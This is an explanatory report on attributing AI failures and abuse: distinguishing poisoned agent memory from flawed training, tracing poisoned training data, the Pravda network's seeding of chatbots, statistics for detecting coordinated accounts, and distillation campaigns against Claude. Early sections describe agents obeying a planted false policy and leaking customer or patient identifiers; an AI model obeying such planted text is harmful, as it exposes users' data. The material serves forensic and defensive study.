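Ahad and colleagues compare these scores with the 53.5% that *Who&When* reported for ordinary failures. They calculate that, at that accuracy, the probability of getting all 64 cases wrong by chance is about 1 in 2 × 10²¹. The comparison is unfair because the *Who&When* methods were designed to identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at what step, not to choose between a bad model and a bad memory. The calculation also assumes that the 64 cases are independent, although the false policies follow a few common patterns.

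A bigger problem is that the correct answer was memory in every case, so a tool that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. To test whether a method can tell the two causes apart, the researchers would also have needed cases in which the model was at fault and the memory was clean.

They also argue, in a theorem, that any series of session logs from a system with poisoned memory could also have come from a badly trained model with clean memory. In the proof, they replace the false policy with harmless filler that the system retrieves in the same way, then suppose a model was trained to break the rule just as often. They treat the two logs as indistinguishable because the filters pass both texts. Tests of the model alone, such as probing it with hostile prompts, therefore can't identify the cause.

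The theorem holds only for an investigator who never reads the retrieved text. Under the paper's definition, the logs include what each agent retrieved, so a person reading them could see that one contains a policy that calls for customer numbers and the other contains filler. In 59 of the 65 cases, the agent cited the false policy in its written reasoning. The proof does support the narrower point that examining the model's behavior alone can't rule out a cause in its memory.

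The researchers propose going beyond reading logs by removing stored documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and rerunning the system until the violation stops. This test found the false policy in 21 of 24 usable attack cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. In the three failures, one model kept producing patient identifiers even after the policy was removed.

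This result also needs caution. The team ran the whole experiment six times before it met their targets, adjusting the procedure and replacing one test document between runs. Two of the earlier runs raised a false alarm, and even zero false alarms in 14 cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost one in five. One model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote most of the candidate policies and was also the main agent, although four other small models obeyed the policies too. The 64 out of 64 result isn't an estimate of how often real investigators get the cause wrong, but the study gives good reason to check stored memory before retraining a model.

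### Tracing behavior back to training data

Searching the training data takes the most resources. Each example changes the model slightly, and a planted behavior usually depends on many examples together, so removing one at a time would have almost no visible effect.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that searches instead for groups of training examples responsible for an attack. It starts from one mistake that an attacker provoked, such as a face recognition system naming the wrong person. The software sorts the training examples into two clusters by how they affect the model, then makes the model "unlearn" one cluster through a short round of extra training. If the model still makes the mistake with at least the same confidence, the software discards that cluster as not responsible. It then divides the remaining examples and repeats the test until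 it can discard nothing more.

The method worked well on image and malware classifiers. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. A search took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours. However, in many of these tests the attacker had poisoned a tenth of the training data, and the models only had to choose from a fixed list of labels. A large language model is trained on far more data, and its answers can draw on scattered examples that nobody planted.

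To trace a language model's harmful answer to its training data, most researchers compare gradients. A gradient is the adjustment that an example would make to the model's weights during training. If a training example and the harmful answer call for similar adjustments, the example may have helped cause the answer. A more elaborate method, the influence function, also estimates how the answer would change if the developer retrained the model without that example.

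In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this fast enough for a full set of fine-tuning data, with software that processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight advanced chips. To test whether the software finds real causes, they used models that had learned to write insecure code and had then become harmful in unrelated conversations. Given one insecure and one secure example at random, the software scored the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

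That is useful for cleaning data but too weak to support an accusation. The test used equal numbers of good and bad examples, whereas an investigator may be looking for a few hundred bad ones among a million. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of those 939,343 examples would flag more than 9,000 harmless ones. Reddy and colleagues also removed the most suspicious fifth of a dataset and found that one type of attack succeeded up to 22% less often against models trained on the rest. A developer can discard many harmless examples for that purpose, but an investigator can't blame everybody who supplied them. Reddy and colleagues note that a related method, LoRIF, has extended gradient tracing to models with 70 billion parameters.

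The most careful check of influence functions gives less encouraging results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that supported a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept only the cases where the model that had seen those sentences got the answer right and the other did not, then tested whether three tracing methods could find the sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten results were correct. For facts, the best results were 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia.

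The errors are dangerous because they look plausible. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, one method mostly returned sentences that mentioned only Paris or only France. Such sentences may have helped the model a little, but an investigator looking for the source of a false claim could accuse a page that never made it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of this "unwarranted blame". They worked with small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and it isn't clear whether the methods do better on larger ones.

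Other recent work also depends on small models or advance preparation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests tracing on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with known bad examples added to their training data, and notes that the bad examples in real training data are not known in advance. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces malicious suggestions from coding assistants back to the files they learned from. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to tag its answers with the name of the dataset responsible. This could narrow a search quickly, but only if the developer added the tags before the incident, and it identifies a dataset rather than the person who tampered with it.

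### Did Russia's Pravda network cause the answers?

Outsiders can't remove a page from a commercial chatbot's search results or retrain its model, so they have to infer the cause from the chatbot's answers. The dispute over the Pravda network shows how uncertain these inferences are. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages.

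In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that the network had "infected" Western AI tools. Its testers asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. They worded each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed it was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% corrected it and 18% gave no real answer. Seven of the chatbots cited the network's articles, and 56 answers contained links to them.

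NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately seeding material for chatbots to pick up. That conclusion is reasonable, because the network's sites attract few human readers, yet by one estimate they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The articles were probably meant for search engines and AI companies' data collectors.

*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, gives a different explanation for the answers. It argues that chatbots cite the network when they find little else. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often while warning that the claims were disputed. These references appeared mainly in answers on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered,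 a gap the researchers call a data void.

The two percentages contradict each other less than they seem to. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and two of its three wordings invited the chatbot to go along with the claims. The other audit was smaller, covered fewer chatbots and took place months later, when companies might already have reacted to the bad publicity.

NewsGuard's figures also leave much of the repetition unexplained. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network, so at least roughly 95 repeated a claim without linking to it. In those cases, the chatbots may have learned the claims from the network during training, found them in the state media it copies, or just agreed with a leading question.

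A deliberate campaign and a data void can exist together, since a propagandist gains most by publishing on topics nobody else covers. There is strong evidence that somebody runs a large campaign, but neither audit shows that it caused a particular answer. A developer could test that by removing the network's pages from the saved search results and rerunning the question, but the auditors could not.

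### Who put it there, and why?

Even when a test proves that a passage caused a harmful answer, the passage may not be an attack. In 2024, Google's AI search feature advised a user whose cheese slid off a pizza to add glue to the sauce. The advice came from a Reddit comment written as a joke. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM can identify the comment, but the fault lay with the system, which presented the joke as real advice.

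Some people plant text without wanting to make a model dangerous. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft investigation that found that, within 60 days, 31 companies in 14 industries had planted text in the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft's title, *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit*, suggests that the motive was commercial. The count alone doesn't show whether any of the companies worked together.

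Investigators need a record of where a passage came from to trace it to a person. Shan and colleagues point out that such records can lead from poisoned examples to an unreliable data supplier or to a server that somebody broke into. In the second case, the records lead only to the server's owner, who is a victim of the attack.

Tracing an attack to its source is easiest when the developer already knows who contributed what. In federated learning, for example, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing an attack to the participants responsible. But a malicious update identifies only a participant's machine or account, which an intruder may have been using.

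## How can investigators tell that many accounts are acting together?

Social media companies have worked on detecting coordinated accounts for longer than AI developers, who have adopted some of their methods and hired some of their staff. For example, Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, used to lead threat intelligence at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, according to OpenAI (2026).

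### What Facebook looks for

Facebook looks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) describes as accounts and Pages working together to deceive people about their identity and activities. (A Page is a public profile for an organization or brand.) Fake accounts have to be central to the campaign for it to count. Facebook had already removed hundreds of Pages and accounts for this behavior by the time its head of cybersecurity policy published a short explanation of the term (Gleicher, 2018).

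Facebook judges accounts by their conduct because the content they post is a poor guide to whether they are acting together. Gleicher pointed out that most posts in these campaigns aren't provably false, and would be acceptable if genuine supporters had written them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* also cites the company's finding that deceptive campaigns reuse real posts to build an audience, and that real people unwittingly share memes that a campaign created.

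The rule about fake accounts excludes a lot of organized activity. In 2020, teenagers on TikTok urged each other to reserve seats at a Trump rally in Tulsa that they didn't plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the stunt wouldn't have met the company's definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior, because it involved no fake accounts. Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) acknowledges gray areas between acceptable and deceptive behavior, and Facebook has milder penalties for some of them, such as warnings and showing posts to fewer people. The researcher Richard Rogers worries that the definition has become too narrow, and asked whether it now lets Facebook keep dubious coordinated posts, according to notes on a talk (snurb.info, *Towards a New Typology for ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour’*, 2024).

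False identities are a useful clue that accounts belong together, but people can also organize an attack under their own names, so an AI developer can't simply adopt Facebook's rule. The 4chan users who told each other how to corrupt Tay could have done it from their ordinary accounts without misleading anyone about who they were.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) still requires both coordination and false identities. The networks it describes vary greatly in size. One, linked to a Russian public relations firm, had 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts. Another, based in Israel and probably working for several clients, had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Some of these accounts used AI to write comments that fit the posts they appeared under.

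Meta found some use of generative AI in every influence network it described. It says it identified the networks through behavior, technical traces and links between accounts, and concludes that these methods still work when AI writes the text. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only the networks Meta caught, and the same methods may have missed others.

Content filters can't detect accounts that haven't posted anything. Meta, for example, found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use later.

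Meta takes down each network as a whole, which makes it harder for the operators to come back. This also makes mistakes more harmful, because one false link between accounts could get a whole group of innocent people banned.

### From shared traits to a cluster

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure for finding such groups. It assumes that independent users behave somewhat differently, so a surprising likeness between accounts needs an explanation. Adapted to an AI developer's records, and with a check against chance added, it works like this:

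1. Choose the traits to compare, starting from a guess about what cooperation would look like. They might be the wording of prompts, the hours of activity, payment cards, devices or network addresses. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
2. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is, giving rare traits more weight than common ones.
3. Estimate how similar the pair would be by chance.
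4. Link the pairs that are much more similar than that, and gather the linked accounts into clusters.
5. Read the activity of each cluster by hand to see whether there is an innocent explanation.

A common way to do the second step is to count how often each account used each item, such as a link or a phrase, and multiply the count by a weight that is higher for rarer items. The weight is ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that half of them shared gets a weight of 1.1, while a link that ten shared gets 6.9.

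Each account then has a list of weighted counts, which the software treats as a vector. To compare two accounts, it multiplies their lists item by item, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. This score, called cosine similarity, is 0 if the accounts have nothing in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

Pacheco and colleagues tested several traits that might link coordinated Twitter accounts. One was having used the same handle, the name on a profile that users can change. A cluster of six accounts shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. There are few innocent explanations for that pattern. For the Hong Kong protests, they linked accounts that posted the same or nearly the same images. They found three clusters, one supporting the protests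 and two opposing them, with 315 accounts in total.

The last step matters because the image test alone was not enough. It found accounts that shared pictures unusually often, but could not show whether they were malicious, or whether people or software ran them. Many of the coordinated accounts in the study behaved like humans, so a tool that detects only bots would have missed them. Similar posts can also have an innocent explanation, such as a news site's share button that writes the same message for everyone.

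AI developers can see where a text was written, which social media companies usually can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT users linked to a Russian network called Rybar who sometimes generated a batch of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world. Readers would have seen similar opinions from seemingly unrelated people, but OpenAI could see that the comments came from the same batch. This is strong evidence that the accounts had a common supplier, but weaker evidence that one person controlled them all, since a supplier can write for several customers.

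### What chance would produce

Pacheco and colleagues mostly used cut-offs, such as keeping the most similar 0.5% or 1% of pairs. A percentage cut-off always returns some pairs, even if nobody is cooperating. The researchers suggested that later work calculate how much similarity would arise by chance, and some of them have now done so.

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list that has one row for each time an account used an item. Shuffling the column of items while keeping the column of accounts fixed leaves every account as active and every item as popular as before, but removes any cooperation. The similarity between accounts in the shuffled data is therefore what chance would produce. Full shuffling would take too much computing, so the paper approximates it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels.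 If *b* of the draws are at least as similar as the real pair, the pair's *p*-value is (1 + *b*)/(1 + 100,000). A small *p*-value means that chance would rarely produce such a close match.

The same similarity between two accounts can be stronger or weaker evidence of coordination depending on how often they post. In data from an influence operation in Cuba, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance would have produced such a match less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, because accounts that post constantly use most of the popular hashtags. Silva and colleagues conclude that the second pair isn't coordinated, but the result shows only that chance could explain their similarity.

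The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, and this assumption causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, and an investigator wants to know how many others resemble one suspicious account. That account has three traits, each found in 1 account in 1,000: an odd opening sentence in its prompts, a particular payment reseller and a particular relay service. If the traits are independent, the chance that another account has all three is 1 in a billion. The investigator should expect about 0.001 matching accounts, so even one match would be surprising.

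Now suppose that a viral post recommended the reseller, and the reseller gives each customer access to the relay and a prompt to try. Anyone who has one of the three traits now has all of them, so together they amount to one piece of evidence. About 1,000 accounts match, and although they had a common source, their users needn't have cooperated or even known about each other.

Meta's report suggests that this kind of supplier is now common. It describes scams in which one group creates accounts and another uses them, and an influence network that seems to have bought some of its fake profiles from account farms. Two unrelated buyers could therefore hold accounts that share a creation date, a naming pattern and a network address.

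The number of comparisons also matters. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If each trait in the invented example has 1,000 equally common values, about 500 of those pairs will match on all three traits by chance, so finding one matching pair in a search of the whole database is very weak evidence. A matching group of four is much better evidence, because the chance of finding one anywhere in the database is only about 1 in 24,000 if the traits are independent.

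*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language accounts active in Japanese-language X, shows how researchers can guard against such coincidences. The researchers started with a set of coordinated accounts and wanted to find others that were helping them. Interactions with the set made up 1.83% of everyone else's reposts and 0.50% of their replies and mentions. For each account, the researchers calculated how likely its number of interactions with the set would be at those rates, then adjusted the results for having tested many accounts.

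They also required that at least half of an account's reposts, replies or quotes go to the coordinated set. Without this rule, they would have flagged some very active users as coordinated over a trivial difference. An account with 10,000 reposts would send about 183 of them to the set at the normal rate. If it sent 250, chance would be very unlikely to produce that many, but 97.5% of its reposts would still have gone elsewhere.

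### How often the methods are wrong

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine collections of Twitter data. Each contained accounts that Twitter had attributed to an influence operation and ordinary accounts that discussed related topics at the time. The researchers scored the method by how often it would rank a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5.

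The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores varied widely between operations. It scored 1.0 on an operation from Venezuela, 0.97 on the one from Cuba, and between 0.60 and 0.67 on three others. On one Iranian operation it scored 0.34, meaning ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the real operation. An investigator facing a new case wouldn't know in advance how well the method would work on it.

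Real searches are also harder than this test. About half of the operations' accounts had too little activity for the method to rank. Nearly half of the remaining accounts belonged to an operation, whereas in ordinary use such accounts would be a tiny minority.

*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) used a more realistic mix of accounts, of which 0.05% to 0.3% belonged to operations. Its software looks for groups of accounts that share both unusual hashtags and suspicious traits, such as an empty profile or constant posting. The table gives the software's scores on four topics. Each score is roughly the share of flagged accounts that belonged to an operation, averaged over stricter and looser settings, and a perfect score is 1.

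| Topic | Accounts in an operation | Score from account traits | Score from hashtags | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 0.30% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Hong Kong | 0.21% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| US election debates | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.17% | 0.0055 | 0.083 | 0.13 |

Combining two kinds of evidence helped every time, and even the worst combined score was 76 times better than guessing. But a score of 0.13 means that most of the flagged accounts were innocent. Investigators can use a score like that to decide which accounts to read first, but it is far too low to justify banning accounts automatically. The real figures may be slightly better, because Smith and colleagues had to assume that Twitter had identified every account in each operation.

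Investigators can also go wrong by studying only the suspected accounts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* that operations run by thirteen states were deliberately working with each other. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* by comparing the operations with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics over the same period. They ran 197 comparisons, covering replies, reposts, links, hashtags and wording, and found no significant sign of cooperation between any two states.

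Accounts run by Qatar, for example, had looked closely connected in the totals to accounts run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. But their pattern of reposts was unremarkable compared with that of ordinary users (*p* = 0.49). This result shows that two groups can interact a lot because they are arguing about the same news. It doesn't prove that no states cooperate, and Pantè and colleagues had comparison data for only some of the known operations.

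An AI developer can run the same kind of check. If a group of suspicious accounts all used a certain phrase on a Tuesday, the developer can count how many unrelated customers used it that day.

### From a suspicious match to a probability

Even strong evidence can leave an innocent explanation more likely if organized attacks are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 of the clusters a developer examines is an organized attack, so the odds are 1 to 99. An investigator finds that all the accounts in one cluster signed up within the same hour, which is 50 times as likely if the cluster is an organized attack as if it isn't. The investigator uses Bayes' rule to multiply the odds by 50, which gives 50 to 99, or a probability of 50/149, about 34%.

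Suppose 100 of 10,000 clusters are organized attacks. If half of the attacks and 1% of the other 9,900 clusters show the sign-up pattern, then 50 attacks and 99 other clusters show it. About a third of the 149 clusters with the pattern are therefore attacks.

A second piece of evidence can greatly raise the probability of an attack if it is independent of the first. If the accounts also share payment details in a way that is 20 times more likely in an attack than otherwise, the odds become 1,000 to 99, and the probability rises to 91%. But if the accounts signed up together because of a viral post, seeing them all send the prompt from that post adds almost no evidence of an attack.

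The Xinjiang data from Smith and colleagues allow a similar calculation with real numbers. In one Chinese operation, 98% of the accounts had an empty profile, compared with 21% of other accounts, and 93% used the hashtag #xinjiang, compared with 12%. If the two traits are independent within each group, and operations make up 0.3% of accounts, an account with both traits still has only about a 10% chance of belonging to the operation.

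The starting odds that a cluster is an organized attack are usually the hardest number to find. A developer may not know what share of its clusters are attacks, because it learns the truth about only some of them. It can still calculate the result for several plausible starting odds and treat with caution any conclusion that holds only for the highest.

### Fans, copied prompts and shared offices

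Some groups coordinate openly and for harmless reasons. Suppose the fans of a discontinued chatbot agree on a public forum to send its developer the same complaint at noon on Friday. The developer's software would probably link their accounts, and the link would be correct because they did coordinate. Whether this is an organized attack depends on the group's aim, and fans who only want to complain aren't attacking the model.

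For one day in October 2018, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found consisted of 404 accounts that had posted the same hashtags in the same order. The posts came from "Backfire Trump", an app that sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. The app produced the pattern, but its users may all have been real people who wanted stricter gun laws.

AI developers most often link unrelated accounts by mistake because the users copied the same prompt. Investigators can often tell whether this happened by tracing the prompt's history. If the first accounts used it before it appeared in public, they probably got it from each other or from a common source. If they used it only afterwards and kept the original spelling mistakes, they probably copied it. People who copy a prompt also tend to try it once or twice and move on, whereas a coordinated group may test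 small variations, with each account continuing where another stopped.

A shared network address is weak evidence of coordination when many people have a good reason to use it. Thirty students may send a chatbot nearly identical questions from one address within ten minutes because a teacher set them the same exercise. An investigator could look at what the accounts do for the rest of the week. The students will probably ask about different things at different times, while 30 accounts run by one script are more likely to keep doing the same work.

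Accounts without shared traits may still be acting together, because capable operators try to remove those traits. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a work report that one group uploaded to ChatGPT. The report recommended creating backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook wouldn't detect the coordination.

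### Campaigns that recruit sincere people

An organized campaign may need only a few insiders if it can persuade other people to do the rest. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher, has argued that influence campaigns are moving in this direction. A 2019 Axios report on one of her talks, *Human actors are changing the spread of disinformation*, compares the change to "switching from employees to volunteers", many of whom believe what they are spreading. In *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, Starbird, Arif and Wilson argue that researchers should study such operations as work done within online crowds.

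The false claims of fraud in the 2020 US election show how this can happen. President Trump and his allies had told supporters to expect fraud, and the Trump campaign gave them online forms for submitting evidence. In September, a self-described journalist posted photographs from an unnamed source that supposedly showed ballots in a California dumpster. They showed envelopes from the 2018 election that officials had properly thrown away. The story spread through about 45,000 tweets in 36 hours, first from the journalist and a partisan website, and later with help from the president's son.

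Some of these people wanted to discredit the election, while others sincerely thought they had found proof of a crime, so neither "organized" nor "organic" describes them all. A search for similar behavior would put them all in one cluster, because they shared the same photographs within hours of each other.

An investigator can make separate findings about the core of a campaign and the crowd around it. Facebook's 2019 policy allows it to remove genuine accounts along with fake ones if they are "directly involved" in a campaign, so the fate of a genuine account depends largely on what the company counts as direct involvement. For an AI developer, evidence of direct involvement might be access to a private list of prompts, payment from the organizers, or a record of reporting results to them. Someone who only found the prompt on a public page belongs to the crowd, however many times they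 sent it.

Recruiting supporters is also a normal part of politics. The researcher Shannon McGregor, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, called coordinated social media efforts by supporters "a routine campaign practice". Evidence that people were asked to take part therefore doesn't show that they were deceived or that their opinions weren't their own.

### When the alarm about a model is itself organized

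In late 2025, a number of accounts on X began to complain that ChatGPT had exposed their data and that their lives had suffered as a result. In the June 2026 report, OpenAI called the claims "entirely false" and judged that the accounts, which it named the "ChatGPT compromise" cluster, were probably part of one network. To a reader, the complaints would have looked like public alarm about a faulty product.

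OpenAI connected them to a second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", whose members had used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons criticizing American technology policy. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and hid their locations. One user described the social media accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for groups of accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts.

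Three kinds of evidence tied the two clusters together:

- **Reposts.** A user in the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster generated a post that accused US intelligence agencies of hacking mobile networks. Accounts that had complained about their ChatGPT data then reposted it. OpenAI says the two sets of accounts interacted repeatedly.
- **A shared target.** Accounts from both clusters quoted the same post by an unrelated person within a few hours. OpenAI checked everyone who had quoted it, and all of them appeared to be fake.
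- **Similar profiles.** All the accounts that quoted the post dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted very little. X appears to have suspended them all without OpenAI's involvement.

The check on everyone who quoted the post is the strongest part of this evidence, because the overlap would have done little to show coordination if hundreds of ordinary users had quoted it too. The profiles are less convincing, since many real people open an account and hardly use it. X's suspensions provide some outside support, but X may have relied on the same signs.

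None of the "ChatGPT compromise" accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company couldn't link them through its own logs as it did with the Rybar comments. It had to rely on their public behavior on X, and said they were "likely" part of the same network. OpenAI also said it couldn't establish which institution the "Tech and Tariffs" operators belonged to. One X account had shared images used by an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI said this wasn't enough to connect the two.

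The report doesn't give the number of accounts in either cluster or how often its methods link accounts by mistake, so readers can't do the kind of calculation that Silva and colleagues recommend. It is still more likely than not that the accounts worked together, mainly because several different signs suggest it.

It also doesn't show whether the complaints were true. Fake accounts can spread a real story, and only OpenAI could check its own systems for a leak. Nimmo told the computer security news site CyberScoop that the breach "never happened". That is plausible, since the complaints OpenAI describes contain no details of a real leak, but readers have to take the company's word for it.

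OpenAI had a stake in both questions. It was the target of the complaints, and CyberScoop noted that it "is not a neutral party" in the argument over data centers because it has sought funding to build them. The same June report described a third group, "Data Center Bandwagon", whose users posed as Americans and blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's introduction calls AI infrastructure, which is part of its own business, a foundation of American technological leadership.

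However, the company found that most of the campaigns' posts got little or no response, and it put "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an influence operation spreads. Nimmo said of the data center campaign, "The debate existed already." Polls support this, although their estimates of opposition differ. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities, while Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites a Harvard/MIT poll that put opposition at 32%.

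In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected OpenAI's report to encourage claims that foreigners were behind the opposition to data centers. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) made the same point and noted that politicians who favored data centers were already making such claims. A small fake campaign can easily be used to discredit a large real one when both share the same messages.

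Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) describes a case from Utah, where the investor Kevin O'Leary was backing a giant data center. O'Leary said an examination of internet addresses had uncovered "two cells" working for the Chinese government, and named a local nonprofit and a political consultancy. Both denied it. O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from China, but the nonprofit's tax records showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, in line with the past decade. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, couldn't rule out secret payments but had found little sign of a Chinese effort. An investigator should expect to find internet addresses in Utah if people there object to a local data center.

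## When is heavy use of a model an organized attempt to copy it?

A company can copy a rival's model without publishing anything. It sends the model questions, saves the answers and trains its own model on them, and the main trace it leaves is in the rival's logs. Outsiders can therefore check less of the evidence than they can for an influence operation, whose operators have to post somewhere.

Engineers call this training method distillation, and it is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation becomes adversarial when somebody collects a model's outputs at scale, without permission, to train a competing model.

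Adversarial distillation is the clearest test of the methods for linking accounts, because investigators can learn so little from the individual requests. A user who asks for help with a break-in reveals what they want, but a distiller's request can look like ordinary work. Anthropic published an approximate version of a prompt that distillers had sent it tens of thousands of times. In it, they only ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which a bank might also ask. Most of a distiller's requests are in what OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that are innocent or abusive depending on their context.

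A developer that accuses a company of adversarial distillation makes three claims: the accounts worked together, the company was behind them, and the company wanted the answers to train a competing model. The developer's logs can be good evidence that the accounts worked together. They are usually weaker evidence of who was behind the accounts, and they can't show what happened to the answers after the model sent them.

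### Who else sends traffic like this?

Several kinds of customer can look like distillers in a simple count of requests.

| Sender | Why the traffic looks like distillation | What investigators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Large business | Its software sends similar prompts all day, perhaps through several accounts | Whether the accounts are in the company's own name and the prompts concern its business |
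| Benchmark tester | It sends thousands of structured questions within hours | Whether the questions belong to a known test and the traffic stops when the test ends |
| Academic researcher | The researcher asks a model to explain its reasoning, over and over with small changes | Whether the work fits a research project that the university can confirm |
| Reseller | It passes on requests from unrelated customers through a pool of accounts | Whether topics and working hours vary widely within one account |

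The amount of traffic is rarely enough to show whether heavy use is an organized attempt to copy a model. A company whose 500 employees each send 20 prompts per working day sends 150,000 in three weeks, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's whole campaign. The same company would need five years to send the 13 million that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax.

### Anthropic's case against three Chinese developers

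On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running separate campaigns to copy Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This table lists the evidence Anthropic gave for each campaign.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Signs that accounts worked together | Signs of who was behind them |
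|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | None given separately; the accounts were of varied types | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
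| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

For the three campaigns together, Anthropic also cited matching network addresses and, in some cases, observations by industry partners. It said it was highly confident in each attribution.

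The 24,000 accounts broke Anthropic's rules regardless of what their users wanted to do, because the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A programmer in Shanghai who only wants help with a bug also has to get around that restriction, so the word "fraudulent" describes how people obtained the accounts and isn't evidence of copying.

#### Did the accounts work together?

The evidence of cooperation is strongest for DeepSeek. Anthropic thought the synchronized traffic was "load balancing", or dividing work among accounts so that none carries too much. The accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Unrelated customers would be unlikely to do both, so someone was almost certainly operating the accounts together.

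Whoever ran the accounts may have been a reseller, however. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which run large networks of accounts and sell access to them. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Shared payment cards and synchronized timing could lead an investigator to the operator of such a network but not to the customer doing the distillation.

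Shared accounts also make the totals harder to interpret. If a distiller and a student use the same pool of accounts, investigators have to separate their requests one by one, or they will count the student's requests as part of the campaign. Anthropic didn't explain how it separated requests, or whether the 24,000 accounts included the network of 20,000.

For Moonshot, Anthropic seems to have reasoned in the opposite order, using the accounts' link to the company as evidence that they were coordinated. It said the variety of accounts made the campaign harder to recognize as coordinated, and then tied it to Moonshot through metadata. Accounts that all trace to one company's staff are probably part of the same campaign. But Anthropic didn't say how many of the hundreds of accounts had such metadata and how many it included because they behaved similarly.

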